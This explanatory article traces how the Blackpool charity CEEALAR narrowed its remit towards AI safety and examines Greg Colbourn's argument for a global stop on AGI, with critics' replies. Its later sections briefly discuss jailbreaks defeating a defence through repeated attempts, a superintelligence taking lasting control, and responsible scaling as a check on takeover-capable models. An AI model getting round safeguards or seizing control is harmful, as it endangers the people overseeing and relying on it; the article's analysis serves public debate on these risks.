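# CEEALAR's turn to AI safety and Greg Colbourn's campaign for a global halt to AGI

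## The EA Hotel and its founder before 2023

The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR) is a charity in the seaside town of Blackpool, in north-west England, that gives people subsidised room and board while they study or work on projects meant to do good. Greg Colbourn founded it in 2018 as the EA Hotel and opened it to every cause that effective altruists work on, but from 2023 it came to prioritise AI safety. Over the same years, Colbourn came to think that safety research would not be enough and that the world had to stop building advanced AI. This raises the question of how far his change of mind explains the charity's change of focus.

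Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Those who work on global health look for cheap, well-tested ways to save lives in poor countries, such as bed nets against malaria. Others work on animal welfare, mostly because farms hold so many animals and so little charitable money goes to helping them. People who work on global catastrophic risks try to prevent global disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI that nobody can control. Effective altruists call a risk an existential risk, or x-risk, if it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

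Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and a short timeline puts it within a few years. The notation p(doom|AGI) means the probability of existential catastrophe if someone builds AGI. Because it assumes AGI is built, a person can doubt that AGI will come soon and still hold a high p(doom|AGI). AI safety is the work of preventing such harm, and a large part of it is alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend.

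### A cheap building in Blackpool

According to the EA Hotel's first fundraising post, published in January 2019, old hotels in Blackpool stood mostly empty and sold for very little because cheap foreign holidays had drawn visitors away, while the council still protected the tourist trade and many owners could not get permission to turn their hotels into housing. Effective altruists had already talked about moving somewhere cheap together, because the cost of living in London and the San Francisco Bay Area pushed people towards safe, short-term plans, but nobody had started a project. Colbourn had made money on cryptocurrencies by the end of 2017 and spent some of it on a hotel, which opened to residents in 2018. *CEEALAR Fundraiser 9* (CEEALAR, 2020) put the price at about £132,000, including the survey and legal fees.

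Residents got a room, meals, housekeeping and a stipend, which was £30 a week in 2019. In return they had to work on, or study towards, something that served effective altruism, and discuss it with the management once a week. Long-term residents also had to describe their work for the hotel's website. Nobody could stay longer than two years. According to CEEALAR, Colbourn ran the hotel without pay, nearly full-time for about the first year and part-time after that.

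The hotel paid no rent, so it could support residents cheaply. In January 2019, when it was full with about 20 residents, it budgeted £6,000 a year for each. By October 2020 it had actually spent about £170,200 on about 11,800 person-days, excluding the cost of the building, or roughly £14.40 a day and £5,300 a year per person. Residents had paid £24,200 of that. The managers at first asked people with salaries or ample savings to cover the cost of their stay voluntarily. In November 2019 the EA Hotel announced a firmer rule: everyone could stay free for six weeks, after which those who could support themselves for two years owed at least £12 a day.

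Admission was easy by the standards of EA funders. The managers set a minimum bar for a project's expected impact and raised it when rooms ran short. Matt Goldenberg, who lived there for several months, said the hotel took everyone while it had space and ranked applicants only when it did not. In a reply under the January 2019 post, Colbourn wrote that he would rather add rooms than become more selective, because he did not want the hotel to end up as exclusive as other sources of EA money.

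*The Case for the EA Hotel* (Goldenberg 2019) made the fullest argument for this policy. Goldenberg thought that talented people with ideas struggled to get funding in the movement because funders wanted a track record, which beginners could not build without money. He didn't think careful vetting would solve this, since nobody can judge a first-time founder well in advance and some of the best ideas look ridiculous at the start. He pointed to the Founder Institute, a start-up training programme that admits most applicants but graduates only about 30% of them. The hotel could similarly admit people freely and select among them later, based on their progress. He also argued that if a donor sponsored the same people individually, most of the money would go to rent, and the people would miss out on the help that residents gave each other. He had seen one resident design another group's randomised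 trial, and a programmer automate a task that was holding up someone else's organisation.

One commenter on Goldenberg's post observed that few residents were founding anything and that many seemed to be studying or blogging. A defender replied that research and writing counted as projects too. An older worry was that free board would attract effective altruists who were unusually bad at making a living. The hotel's managers answered with a survey of 19 of their 20 residents in January 2019. Fifteen said they would have been doing the same work anyway, but estimated that living at the hotel let them do 2.2 times as much of it on average. I would not rely on that multiplier, because residents were guessing what they would have done elsewhere while they were still living at the hotel. In November 2019 the managers cited it as a sign that the hotel already made a large difference to the median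 resident, though they expected most of the value to come from a handful of people whose careers the hotel would change.

### What the first residents worked on

The same survey asked residents which causes interested them, and the EA Hotel published the answers.

| Cause area of interest, January 2019 | Residents (of 19) |
|---|---|
| AI safety and the far future | 13 |
| EA operations, management and earning to give | 7 |
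| Animal welfare | 4 |
| Development and poverty relief | 3 |
| Mental health | 2 |
| Cause prioritisation | 2 |
| Policy | 1 |

Thirteen of the 19 residents named the far future as a cause, but they could name several causes (the answers add up to 32), and concern for the far future covers much more than AI. The figure therefore doesn't show that the hotel focused on AI safety from its first year. The hotel also published short biographies of 22 people, including Colbourn and some former guests, and by those descriptions only seven or eight were working mainly on AI safety or on strategy against existential risk. Three of them belonged to RAISE, a project to build an online course for new AI safety researchers. Others were studying whether invertebrates can suffer, writing about wellbeing in health policy, finishing a thesis on how much morality can demand of us, and programming a video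 game to raise money for the world's poorest.

In November 2019, the managers produced a better measure by counting residents' time instead of their interests. About half of all residents to date had focused on AI safety or x-risk, and they accounted for roughly 45% of all person-days spent at the hotel. The category still mixes AI with other existential risks, so the share for AI safety alone must have been somewhat lower. The managers described their admissions as cause-neutral, and the figure presumably reflects who applied, since a person can learn machine learning or write about decision theory from a cheap room in Blackpool, while much work on global health has to happen elsewhere.

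The list of outputs for the following year, up to October 2020, shows a stronger tilt in the same direction. Of the 13 people on it, nine had at least one entry under AI safety or x-risk, compared with two under global health and development and one under animal welfare. Some of the entries are classified generously. One "AI safety" entry records a resident's enrolment in a computing degree, and an x-risk entry concerns food shortages caused by Covid-19 and locusts. But one of the more lasting results of the early years came from AI safety. Linda Linsefors, who trained as a physicist, arrived as an independent AI safety researcher, tried several things that didn't work out, and found that she was good at organising events. She said in 2020 that AI Safety Support, an organisation that helps people enter the field, would probably not have existed without the hotel.

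AI safety and related causes already took up nearly half of the time spent at the hotel when no rule favoured them. Any later narrowing of the hotel's focus started from that share rather than from an even spread of causes.

### Short of money, and a new name

The hotel nearly closed twice in 2019. In the spring it was short by about £5,000 a month and within a month of giving residents notice. *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel*, a forum post from that time, suggests that the hotel lacked funds because the people most excited about it were those who hoped to live there, and they had little money to give. By October it was almost out of funds again. CEEALAR (2019), in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5*, put running costs at about £5,700 a month and asked for enough to cover even one month. Small donors sent some £9,500 within two weeks, which together with late payments from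 residents kept the hotel open into the new year. Earlier in 2019 Colbourn had bought the derelict building next door for £47,000 of his own money, so that the hotel could expand if it survived.

Institutional funders were reluctant to support the hotel. Nicole Ross, who evaluated applications for the Centre for Effective Altruism's EA Grants programme, explained publicly, with Colbourn's permission, why she did not want to fund its general costs. She had concerns about its management, including how it selected guests and projects, about the problems that can arise when a community lives together, and about how it had handled the press. The openness that Goldenberg admired was part of what deterred her. Her colleague Julia Wise added that nothing had gone badly wrong at the hotel and that most projects do not get grants.

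The EA Hotel changed its name to CEEALAR when it applied for charity status. CEEALAR explained that "hotel" sounded too much like a business and that the new name described what the place did, though several supporters asked for something easier to pronounce. The Charity Commission's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* entry, in the official register for England and Wales, gives the registration date as 3 June 2020 and lists Colbourn as chair of the trustees from that day. The charity's legal objects are to advance learning and research "in all fields of academic study" by providing accommodation, and to promote the efficient use of charitable resources. They don't mention AI or any other cause. The offer to residents barely changed, except that the charity could no longer subsidise people who were earning money to donate it.

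By then the pandemic had stopped the charity from taking new guests for five months, and the number of people in the building had fallen from a high of 24 to six, according to CEEALAR's *Updates from the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* from late 2020. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to work on existential risk, gave $50,000, which was meant to cover six months but would last longer with so few people to feed. By June 2022 the charity had received over $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* page. Tallinn is that fund's main backer, so the two sums may overlap. Donors concerned about existential risk were therefore funding the charity well before it changed its remit.

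### Colbourn on AI risk before GPT-4

Colbourn came to AI safety as an interested amateur, with a doctorate in Earth system modelling and experience running a 3D printing business. In early 2019 he had read a little about AI safety and hoped to read more. Three years later he thought it urgent. In *AGI x-risk timelines*, posted on 1 March 2022, Colbourn (2022) argued against planning around the median forecast, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Forecasters usually lead with the median, and most effective altruists had in mind one between 2050 and 2060. Colbourn wanted forecasters to lead instead with the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of having arrived, and wanted that year treated as the deadline for solving alignment.

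Planning by the 10% year is a form of insurance against disaster. Anyone who aims to be ready by the median year accepts a 50% chance that AGI comes first. If, for illustration, p(doom|AGI) is 30% when AGI arrives before anyone is ready, planning by the median leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe before the preparations are complete (0.5 × 0.3), while planning by the 10% year leaves 3%. Colbourn borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's analogy that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing within 10 to 15 years, humanity would be doing far more than it was doing about AI. He called it "crunch time" when the 10% year was within a decade, and he believed it already was.

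That last claim drew the sharpest replies. Colbourn had written of an increasingly broad consensus, and his main evidence was an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, of more than a 10% chance within 14 years. Stefan Schubert, a researcher in the movement, objected that 14 years is not ten and that one person's estimate, however many experts he consulted, is not a consensus. Colbourn granted that Karnofsky's figure might mean only 6% or 7% within ten years, but said this would hardly change what he did. Another commenter reported that a 2019 survey gave about 8% by 2032. I think Schubert was right about the word "consensus", though the argument for planning by an early date holds whether the figure is 7% or 10%.

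Colbourn conceded more on p(doom|AGI), the probability of doom given AGI. His first draft stated that most people in alignment would put it above 50%. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that this was wrong, and Colbourn replaced the claim with the median from a survey of people working on AI risk, which was 30%. The lower number surprised him, and he asked what would make AGI safe by default. He already understood doom to mean an outcome in which almost nothing of value remains.

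When Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research group Rethink Priorities, asked what the movement should do differently if it accepted his argument, Colbourn answered that it should put 100 to 1,000 times more resources into the problem. He did not yet call for a halt. (In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) reissued the argument with a treaty banning superintelligent AI in place of alignment.) His own charity, whose trustees he chaired, continued to take people from every field while he wrote that AGI should be an immediate priority.

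From November 2021 to November 2022, Colbourn worked on a plan for a fellowship that would pay the world's most capable people enormous sums to work on alignment. In August 2022 he asked forum readers for names in a question titled *Who would you have on your dream team for solving AGI Alignment?* One reader feared that he would annoy important people and damage the field's reputation. Colbourn replied that many people had suggested the mathematician Terence Tao, but that as far as he knew, nobody in the movement had written to Tao.

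Colbourn was about to publish the plan when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed many EA projects, collapsed in November 2022. A proposal to spend so freely suddenly looked tasteless, and he did not publish it until 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In a note at the top of *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) wrote that it was now too late for such a plan to be the best option, and that the priority was a global moratorium on AGI.

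## How CEEALAR narrowed its remit, 2023 to 2026

By the end of March 2023 Colbourn was calling for a global moratorium on AGI. Over the next three years CEEALAR narrowed its remit, first to global catastrophic risks (GCRs) and then to a list of causes headed by AI safety. A charity focused on AI safety would turn away someone who studies pandemics, whom a GCR charity could accept, but it would welcome a researcher who hopes to make advanced AI safe enough to build. Supporters of a moratorium think nobody should build it for now, and many people in AI safety disagree. CEEALAR never wrote support for a moratorium into its remit, although in July 2023 Colbourn invited people working towards one to apply for a place.

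### The loss of the largest donor

In 2023 CEEALAR still presented itself as open to people working on any cause. Its operations manager, answering questions on Colbourn's behalf on the fundraising site Manifund, wrote that the charity existed to train promising people "from diverse cause areas". He estimated that between a third and half of its guests at any one time worked on AI safety, close to the share in 2019.

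Then the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by then CEEALAR's largest donor, turned it down. In November 2023 CEEALAR announced that it had enough money to operate for less than four months. It set out to raise £25,000, and Colbourn promised to match donations up to that amount. The full £50,000 would keep the building open until the end of May 2024, long enough to apply for another round of grants. Colbourn intended the match partly as a test of whether anyone else valued the place. He thought it 90% likely that he would cover the shortfall through May if donors didn't use up the match, but only 65% likely if hardly anyone else gave.

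Soon afterwards CEEALAR had about three months of funding left. *How The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research would use additional funding* put its running costs at £12,500 a month, or £625 (about $750) for each of 20 grantees, the residents whose stays the charity subsidises. The charity had also become more selective about whom it admitted, which Colbourn had wanted to avoid in 2019. To show donors what a month's funding could achieve, it listed three results from October 2023. All three involved AI, although the appeal did not restrict the charity to that field. A former data scientist had won a place on an AI fellowship, two residents had secured funding to launch ML4Good UK, which runs AI safety bootcamps, and a physicist moving into AI safety had a paper on language models accepted.

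### From "high impact work" to catastrophic risks

On 19 December 2023 CEEALAR published a revised theory of change, its account of how its activities should lead to the results it wants. It had previously spoken of supporting "high impact work", but now aimed to increase the number and quality of effective altruists working to reduce GCRs, "in areas such as Advanced AI, Biosecurity, and Pandemic Preparedness". It wanted people already in those fields, or people with achievements elsewhere who hoped to move into them.

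CEEALAR's earlier terms were far looser. On an older version of its website, it invited applications from people who wanted to study economics, philosophy, science, AI or programming for a charitable purpose. An applicant's work had to seem likely to do at least as much good as donating the cost of the stay to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty.

CEEALAR gave three reasons for the change: the current needs of the world, the wider movement's resulting focus on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), and its own applicants, more than 95% of whom had focused on GCRs in recent months. It also argued that training courses alone did not bring enough new people into GCR work, and that it could help for only $750 per grantee per month. A funder could support one person for six months for $4,500 instead of $45,000. The low cost is a reason to fund CEEALAR, but it has little to do with which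 causes CEEALAR should serve, since a cheap room is just as useful to someone working on malaria.

The $750 figure is also based on full occupancy. CEEALAR's *Applications open*, a call for grantees from 9 February 2024, gave the usual number of people as between 12 and 20. With 12, the same monthly costs would be more than £1,000 per person. Later in 2024, CEEALAR quoted just under $1,000 a month per person at its target of 20.

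The 95% figure matters more because it is the best evidence that the charity was following its applicants. CEEALAR did not say how many people it was counting, and there may not have been many, since in mid-2024 it was aiming for between five and twelve applications a month. The figure covers every kind of GCR, so it doesn't show how many applicants worked on AI. It is also much higher than the estimate, made the same year, that a third to half of guests worked on AI safety. Both could be right if the applicants had changed quickly or if many of them worked on other catastrophic risks. But people apply to places that seem to want them, and Colbourn had been publicly inviting moratorium campaigners since July. The percentage alone is not enough to tell whether the charity was responding to its applicants or attracting them through its reputation.

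### Whose priorities?

A former resident who worked in global health thought CEEALAR made a good case for its low costs but was disappointed by the narrowing, and asked whether it had happened mainly because the trustees thought global catastrophic risks far more important than other causes. The question was fair, since CEEALAR's older rules let any single trustee veto an application.

The reply under the CEEALAR post almost certainly came from Colbourn. Its writer considered slowing down AI the top cause but was also keen on most others, including global health, and said this was why the project had originally been open. He wrote that the change was "mainly a reflection of what's been happening on the ground" among applicants and potential funders. These views match those Colbourn expressed under his own name in *Greg_Colbourn's Shortform*, where he announced that he would step back from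 running the charity to spend more time on slowing, pausing or stopping AGI. He had for some time considered this the most important, neglected and urgent cause.

The theory of change did not list funders among its three reasons, but they are still the easiest part of the explanation to believe, because the charity had just lost its largest donor and had only a few months' money left. The part about trustees is harder to dismiss than the reply suggests. CEEALAR put the needs of the world first among its published reasons, and did so again in its review of 2023. Putting them first required someone at the charity to judge which causes matter most.

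Another commenter defended the decision on practical grounds. Donors interested in global health usually prefer to fund direct work such as malaria nets, and people who want to start a global health charity can get more specialised help from Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains founders. Funders can also judge a project more easily if it does one kind of thing, and residents with a shared interest have more to offer each other. These arguments would hold even if global health and GCRs were equally important. Someone else suggested replacing "EA" with "GCR" in the charity's name so that the name matched its narrower remit, but CEEALAR kept the name.

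In practice the new remit was already mostly about AI. In its review of 2023, published in January 2024, CEEALAR reported that 80% of the former residents who answered its survey were working in effective altruism, most of them on AI safety. Nearly all the grantees whose achievements it highlighted had also been working on AI. But CEEALAR also hosted a retreat for ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster.

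### An AI Winter in Blackpool

The winter fundraiser missed its target. Donations from former residents and supporters funded several more months, but the charity had just over one month's money left when it received further help. According to CEEALAR, an emergency grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) covered the rest of 2024. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which supports projects that serve the movement as a whole, then funded another full year. By mid-2024 the charity had enough money for about a year and a half.

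EAIF had refused to fund CEEALAR before, and CEEALAR had once publicly asked the fund whether it saw any role for this kind of housing. The refusals and the later grant fit the view that a narrower remit made the charity easier to fund, as does its rescue by an AI safety fund. But CEEALAR also credited experienced effective altruists who had advised it on improving what it offered and explaining its value to funders, so better applications might have succeeded without any change of cause.

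CEEALAR announced an "AI Winter" in the same update as the grants, jokingly borrowing the term for a period when AI research loses funding and enthusiasm. From September until the end of the year, it would direct its outreach and programming towards AI safety. It said it had hosted people in that field since 2018 and was now "going all in". It also admitted that it had not planned much yet and asked readers for ideas.

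AI Winter was the first time CEEALAR made it a policy to put AI safety ahead of other catastrophic risks. The policy governed only advertising and events, and only for four months. CEEALAR did not announce that it would stop admitting grantees who worked on pandemics, and patrons, who pay their own way, did not have to work on any particular cause. The earlier move to GCRs was also still provisional, since CEEALAR told donors that in 2024 it was "experimenting with" the narrower focus.

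CEEALAR has held at least one event of the kind it had in mind, the *AI Safety Entrepreneurship Hackathon*. The research group Apart Research organised the weekend event in Blackpool, where the four attendees tried to turn safety research into plans for new companies.

### Four months' money again

By November 2025, CEEALAR had a new full-time director, and Colbourn still chaired the trustees. The charity's finances were almost back to where they had been two years earlier. It reported that it had about four months' runway and urgently needed £30,000 to repair a roof at risk of collapse. Only 16% of its budget came from sources other than institutional funders, a share it hoped to raise to 30%.

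The larger sums in the appeal do not agree. CEEALAR gave its full 2026 budget as £270,000 and its funding gap for that year as £330,000, which it described as about 90% of the budget. A £330,000 gap would imply a budget of about £367,000, while a £270,000 budget would imply a gap of about £243,000. CEEALAR also wanted to extend its runway to at least 18 months, and 14 more months at the budgeted rate would cost £315,000, so the larger figure may include reserves, though this is a guess. Either budget would be much higher than the 2023 running costs of £12,500 a month, or £150,000 a year. The charity now had a paid director and planned to expand its programmes and capacity.

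CEEALAR supported the appeal with its own figures. It had hosted 66 grantees so far in 2025, which it called a 36% rise on the year before. That implies about 49 in 2024, down from 60 in 2023, so much of the growth was a recovery from that drop. It also claimed that residents were 106% more productive than they would otherwise have been, but did not explain the calculation. The figure presumably comes from the survey that every guest must complete at the end of their stay. If so, it has the same weakness as the multiplier from the 2019 survey. The charity planned to start following former residents' careers at 6, 12 and 24 months, which would give donors firmer evidence.

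### A fellowship, and the case against it

CEEALAR's main new plan for 2026 was a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people with backgrounds in policy, law, operations or technical work. Fellows would have mentors and hear talks from experts. CEEALAR also proposed two hackathons of one or two weeks each, and asked forum readers whether it should favour structured programmes like these or the open-ended stays it had always offered.

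One reader answered that the movement already had plenty of AI safety fellowships and lacked a place where people could work "without constantly performing for funders". Chris Leong, a former resident who now organises AI safety work in Australia and New Zealand, thought the charity would learn more by trying a structured programme. He didn't want it to become a copy of MATS, an established and very selective training programme for alignment researchers. Others, including someone from MATS, didn't object to copies, because they would give people who narrowly missed a place at MATS another way to show their ability.

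Funding also influenced this decision. CEEALAR's openness had put off a grant-maker in 2019 and was still losing the charity support. When a commenter remarked that funders find a self-contained programme easier to grasp, CEEALAR agreed. It said that subsidised housing for self-directed people was vague and hard to evaluate, while a fellowship with tracked outcomes was something funders could measure, and that this was part of why it was building one.

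The sharpest objection came from Sasha Cooper, a trustee until 2023, who commented under the name Arepo. Cooper was happy for CEEALAR to run structured programmes but feared that they would replace the open-ended stays, which had provided much of the hotel's distinctive value. To Cooper, giving those up looked like overcommitting to the belief that AI would bring doom within the next few years, a belief Cooper considered rightly niche even among effective altruists. Cooper accepted that the charity might have to follow the funding for now and could change course "if the world doesn't end in 2027", but advised it not to get locked in.

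CEEALAR replied that it was not abandoning open residencies or betting on a short timeline. It described its scope as AI safety and the reduction of global catastrophic risks, while "remaining roughly cause-neutral but EA-aligned", and said it was going where talent and opportunities were concentrated. The reply is convincing on timelines, because newcomers to a research field often need years to become useful, and a three-month course for them would be an odd choice for anyone who expected catastrophe in 2027. The claim to be cause-neutral is less convincing. In 2019 the managers had used the same term for a policy of taking people from any cause, but by 2025 the charity had spent two years recruiting for one group of causes.

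### Who can stay in 2026

In its newest statement of remit, on its application page, CEEALAR describes its purpose in 2026 as "Accelerating AI Safety and other EA Cause Areas". This puts AI safety first but otherwise sounds as broad as the old EA Hotel's remit. The terms for grantees are narrower. Subsidised places are for people working on AI safety, GCRs or longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. CEEALAR asks applicants to explain why their project matters for reducing existential risk, though elsewhere on the page it welcomes work to improve the long-term future.

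Grantees pay between nothing and £900 a month, depending on their means, and stay for up to six weeks at first. They can extend to a year, half the 2019 limit. The charity still doesn't require credentials. Someone working on malaria or farm animals who can't connect the work to the long-term future would have to come as a patron, at £30 a night or more.

The page lists these two kinds of stay and no fellowship, which suggests that the three-month programme had not begun, or at least was not recruiting there. Part of the idea remains in the admissions process. CEEALAR may now delay a decision until eight weeks before an applicant's proposed arrival, to assemble groups of residents who will work well alongside each other. Both campaigners for a moratorium and safety researchers who oppose one could apply on these terms.

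## Colbourn's argument for a global stop, and the replies

Colbourn published his full case for a moratorium on 12 October 2023, two months before CEEALAR narrowed its remit to catastrophic risks. He had made a more alarmed version of it that spring in an essay called "AGI rising", when he thought there might be only months left to act. In *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, Colbourn (2023) argued from three premises:

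1. AGI is zero to five years away.
2. If anyone builds it, it will probably kill everyone. He put p(doom|AGI) at about 90%.
3. Safety research is too far behind to catch up in that time.

Colbourn concluded that work on the most capable AI models must stop worldwide until nearly all experts agree it is safe to resume, or until the world's people vote to go ahead anyway.

Calling this the "only reasonable hope" also assumes that no other plan would work, and he dealt with the alternatives briefly. A crash programme on alignment would have to solve, by a deadline, a problem that nobody knew how to solve even in theory. Some people hoped for a "pivotal act", using a partly aligned AI to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one, but that would require a degree of alignment that nobody had achieved. He thought governments might well act only after a smaller disaster, as they did with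 Covid and Chernobyl, but the first AI disaster might be one that humanity could not recover from.

### The compute forecast

The first premise rests largely on a forecast of computing power. Developers measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer steps, so forecasters also use effective FLOP, which treats doubling an algorithm's efficiency as equivalent to doubling the compute.

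Colbourn took his growth rates from the research group Epoch AI. Training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year and algorithms were improving 2.5-fold, so effective compute was growing 10.5-fold a year. He started from about 1E25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) for GPT-4 in 2022. At that rate, effective compute would reach roughly 1E28 FLOP in 2025 and 1E31 in 2028.

He thought a model in that range would probably be AGI. One reason was an extrapolation of scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects on which 90% counts as expert level. The other was Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report, which estimates how much compute AGI would need by comparing AI with the human brain. One of its hypotheses is that training an AGI takes about as much computation as a brain performs between birth and adulthood, and Colbourn took a figure of about 1E28 from it. He took 1E31 from another, in which a network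 of roughly the brain's size learns from tasks that give quick feedback. The report's other hypotheses required much more compute.

Colbourn's compute forecast has held up well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, slightly faster than he assumed. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5E26 FLOP. Colbourn's growth rate for compute alone implies about 7E26 for that year. If algorithms improved as fast as he assumed, the Grok 4 run amounted to about 8E27 effective FLOP, close to the 1E28 he forecast.

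Reaching 1E31 in 2028 would take about 1,250 times Grok 4's effective compute. If better algorithms made compute about 16 times as effective over three years, the training run would still have to be about 80 times as large. Fivefold annual growth in training compute would be enough, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A single run would therefore have to use a rising share of the world's chips or last longer.

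The step from compute to AGI is weaker. Models have passed 90% on MMLU without being AGI. John Halstead, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, pointed out in a comment on the essay that most specialists in language technology who were surveyed doubted that scaling alone would lead to human-level AI. Colbourn replied that the survey predated GPT-4 and that a new one would show more agreement. Chris Leong wished the survey had asked about scaling combined with small improvements and clever prompting, which is closer to what happened. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

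The evaluator METR measures models' abilities more directly. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's chart of these horizons with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizons doubled every four months on the original chart, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. A forecaster's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have overtaken. The trend is more reliable than the estimates of individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,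 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the same tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

Models still do worse at work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. So AI in late 2026 still falls short of AGI. But Colbourn's five years run until October 2028 and horizons are doubling several times a year, so his first premise remains plausible.

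### Four problems, all of them unsolved

Colbourn argued that AGI would probably be fatal because it poses four problems, and failing at any one of them would be enough for doom. Outer alignment means giving an AI a goal that captures what people really want. Inner alignment means getting the AI to adopt that goal in training, rather than another goal that produces the same behaviour. The other two problems would remain even if both of these were solved. One is misuse, since a terrorist could use an obedient AI. The other is coordination between actors, because AIs that each serve their owners faithfully could still end up at war with one another.

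The chance of solving all four problems can be much lower than the chance of solving any one. To use invented numbers, if humanity had a 56% chance of solving each problem and the chances were independent, the chance of solving all four would be 0.56⁴, or about 10%. A 90% chance of solving all four would require a chance of about 97% for each. The chances are probably linked, since AI that helped researchers with one problem might help with the others, and this would make solving all four more likely than the multiplication suggests.

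Colbourn gave no such calculation. In a footnote, he attributed almost all of the remaining 10% to exotic factors, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation or that objective moral truths exist. He therefore gave almost no weight to humanity solving the four problems in time.

Colbourn was confident because he believed that solutions would have to be perfect, since a superintelligence would find any gap. To show how far off this was, he cited a defence that stopped only about 90% of jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. He wrote that a determined terrorist would not give up after one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. He also doubted that anyone could make superhuman AI safe even in principle, and mentioned researchers who were trying to prove it impossible.

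Colbourn demands perfect alignment, which is more than his conclusion needs. Parents pass their values on imperfectly and humanity survives. Colbourn rejected this comparison because an AI would have far more power than people and the first superintelligence might take lasting control. But he allowed in the same footnote that an imperfectly aligned AI might keep most of the cosmos for itself and leave people the Earth. He counted that as an existential catastrophe, but it doesn't meet his definition of doom in this essay, which is human extinction. Misuse or a war between AIs could also kill billions and leave survivors. The four problems make a good case that something would go badly wrong, but a weaker case for a 90% chance that everyone dies.

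Colbourn offered $1,000 for a convincing "gears-level" argument against a high p(doom|AGI), meaning one that explains step by step how things would turn out well. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that neither side had gears-level arguments. In his view, Colbourn's claim that all the doom would flow through the tiniest crack was a vague intuition, and so were the hopes that AIs would help with many tasks or would find it hard to conspire. Colbourn answered that his claim followed from the unsolved problems and the greater power of a superintelligence, and that someone should be able to formalise it. Ngo said nobody had come close, and that the most obvious explanation was that they couldn't. Ngo's point counts against confident optimism as much as against Colbourn's 90% estimate, but Colbourn had put a number on his intuition.

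### How much risk the argument needs

Halstead questioned whether Colbourn needed such a high number, citing surveys of AI researchers that put the risk from rogue AI at about 5%. In a forecasting tournament, professional forecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and specialists gave 3%. The tournament figures also reflect doubt about whether AGI will arrive by then, so they are not estimates of p(doom|AGI). Colbourn objected that the surveys predated GPT-4 and that he still didn't understand where the other 95% came from.

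Halstead advised Colbourn to argue from a 1% risk, which would be enough for his conclusion and upset fewer people. Colbourn replied that he would rather state what he believed, and he later bet money on his forecast. He added that the argument might work at 1%, but people weren't acting as if it did, even in effective altruism, where he guessed that the average p(doom|AGI) was closer to 10%. Another commenter, Isaac Dunn, told Colbourn that he came across as overconfident and that this hurt his case.

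The essay does include an argument for readers who think the risk is low. A 10% risk to everyone alive means about 800 million deaths in expectation (Colbourn rounded this to a billion), and he thought it outrageous to impose such a gamble on the world without a vote. This is a strong argument for asking people first, but less clearly one for an indefinite stop. At a risk of 1%, a stop would give up a 99% chance of whatever good AGI might do. When others raised AGI's benefits, Colbourn replied that these were speculative until someone solved alignment, misuse and coordination, but that reply assumes the high risk that Halstead wanted him to argue without.

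### A stop, and how to end one

Colbourn called for a "stop" rather than a "pause" because he wanted a halt with no end date. It could begin in one country or with partial rules, as long as the goal remained a global halt, with strict limits on computing power and data. The agreement would include a procedure for deciding when experts had reached a consensus on safety. Developers would then scale up slowly, testing as they went. Ideally, a global referendum would approve the restart, and he accepted that people might vote to go ahead even if experts still put the risk at 1% or 10%. He thought safety researchers would have at least five years of useful work to do during the stop, much of it on existing models.

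Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put p(doom) at about 80% and took short timelines seriously, but he still thought a global stop was unworkable. He is a counterexample to Colbourn's claim, in the first line of the essay, that opponents of stopping have either long timelines or a low p(doom). Hubinger preferred responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which let a developer continue only if its safety measures match the dangers that tests reveal, and he wanted governments to enforce them.

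A commenter called Akash asked what would happen if several companies were within months of building an AI that could take over. Hubinger answered that the leading company would have to stop until it could show that it understood its model well enough to continue. If it couldn't, its rivals would catch up and have to stop there too. This is a conditional stop, and it works only if tests detect the danger early enough. Colbourn thought AGI was too close for that. He called responsible scaling almost a contradiction in terms, and he distrusted the companies' claim that they needed more capable models to study safety, because it suited their commercial interests. Kinniment and colleagues found that relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure, which is a problem for Hubinger's plan, though governments could set cautious thresholds to allow for it.

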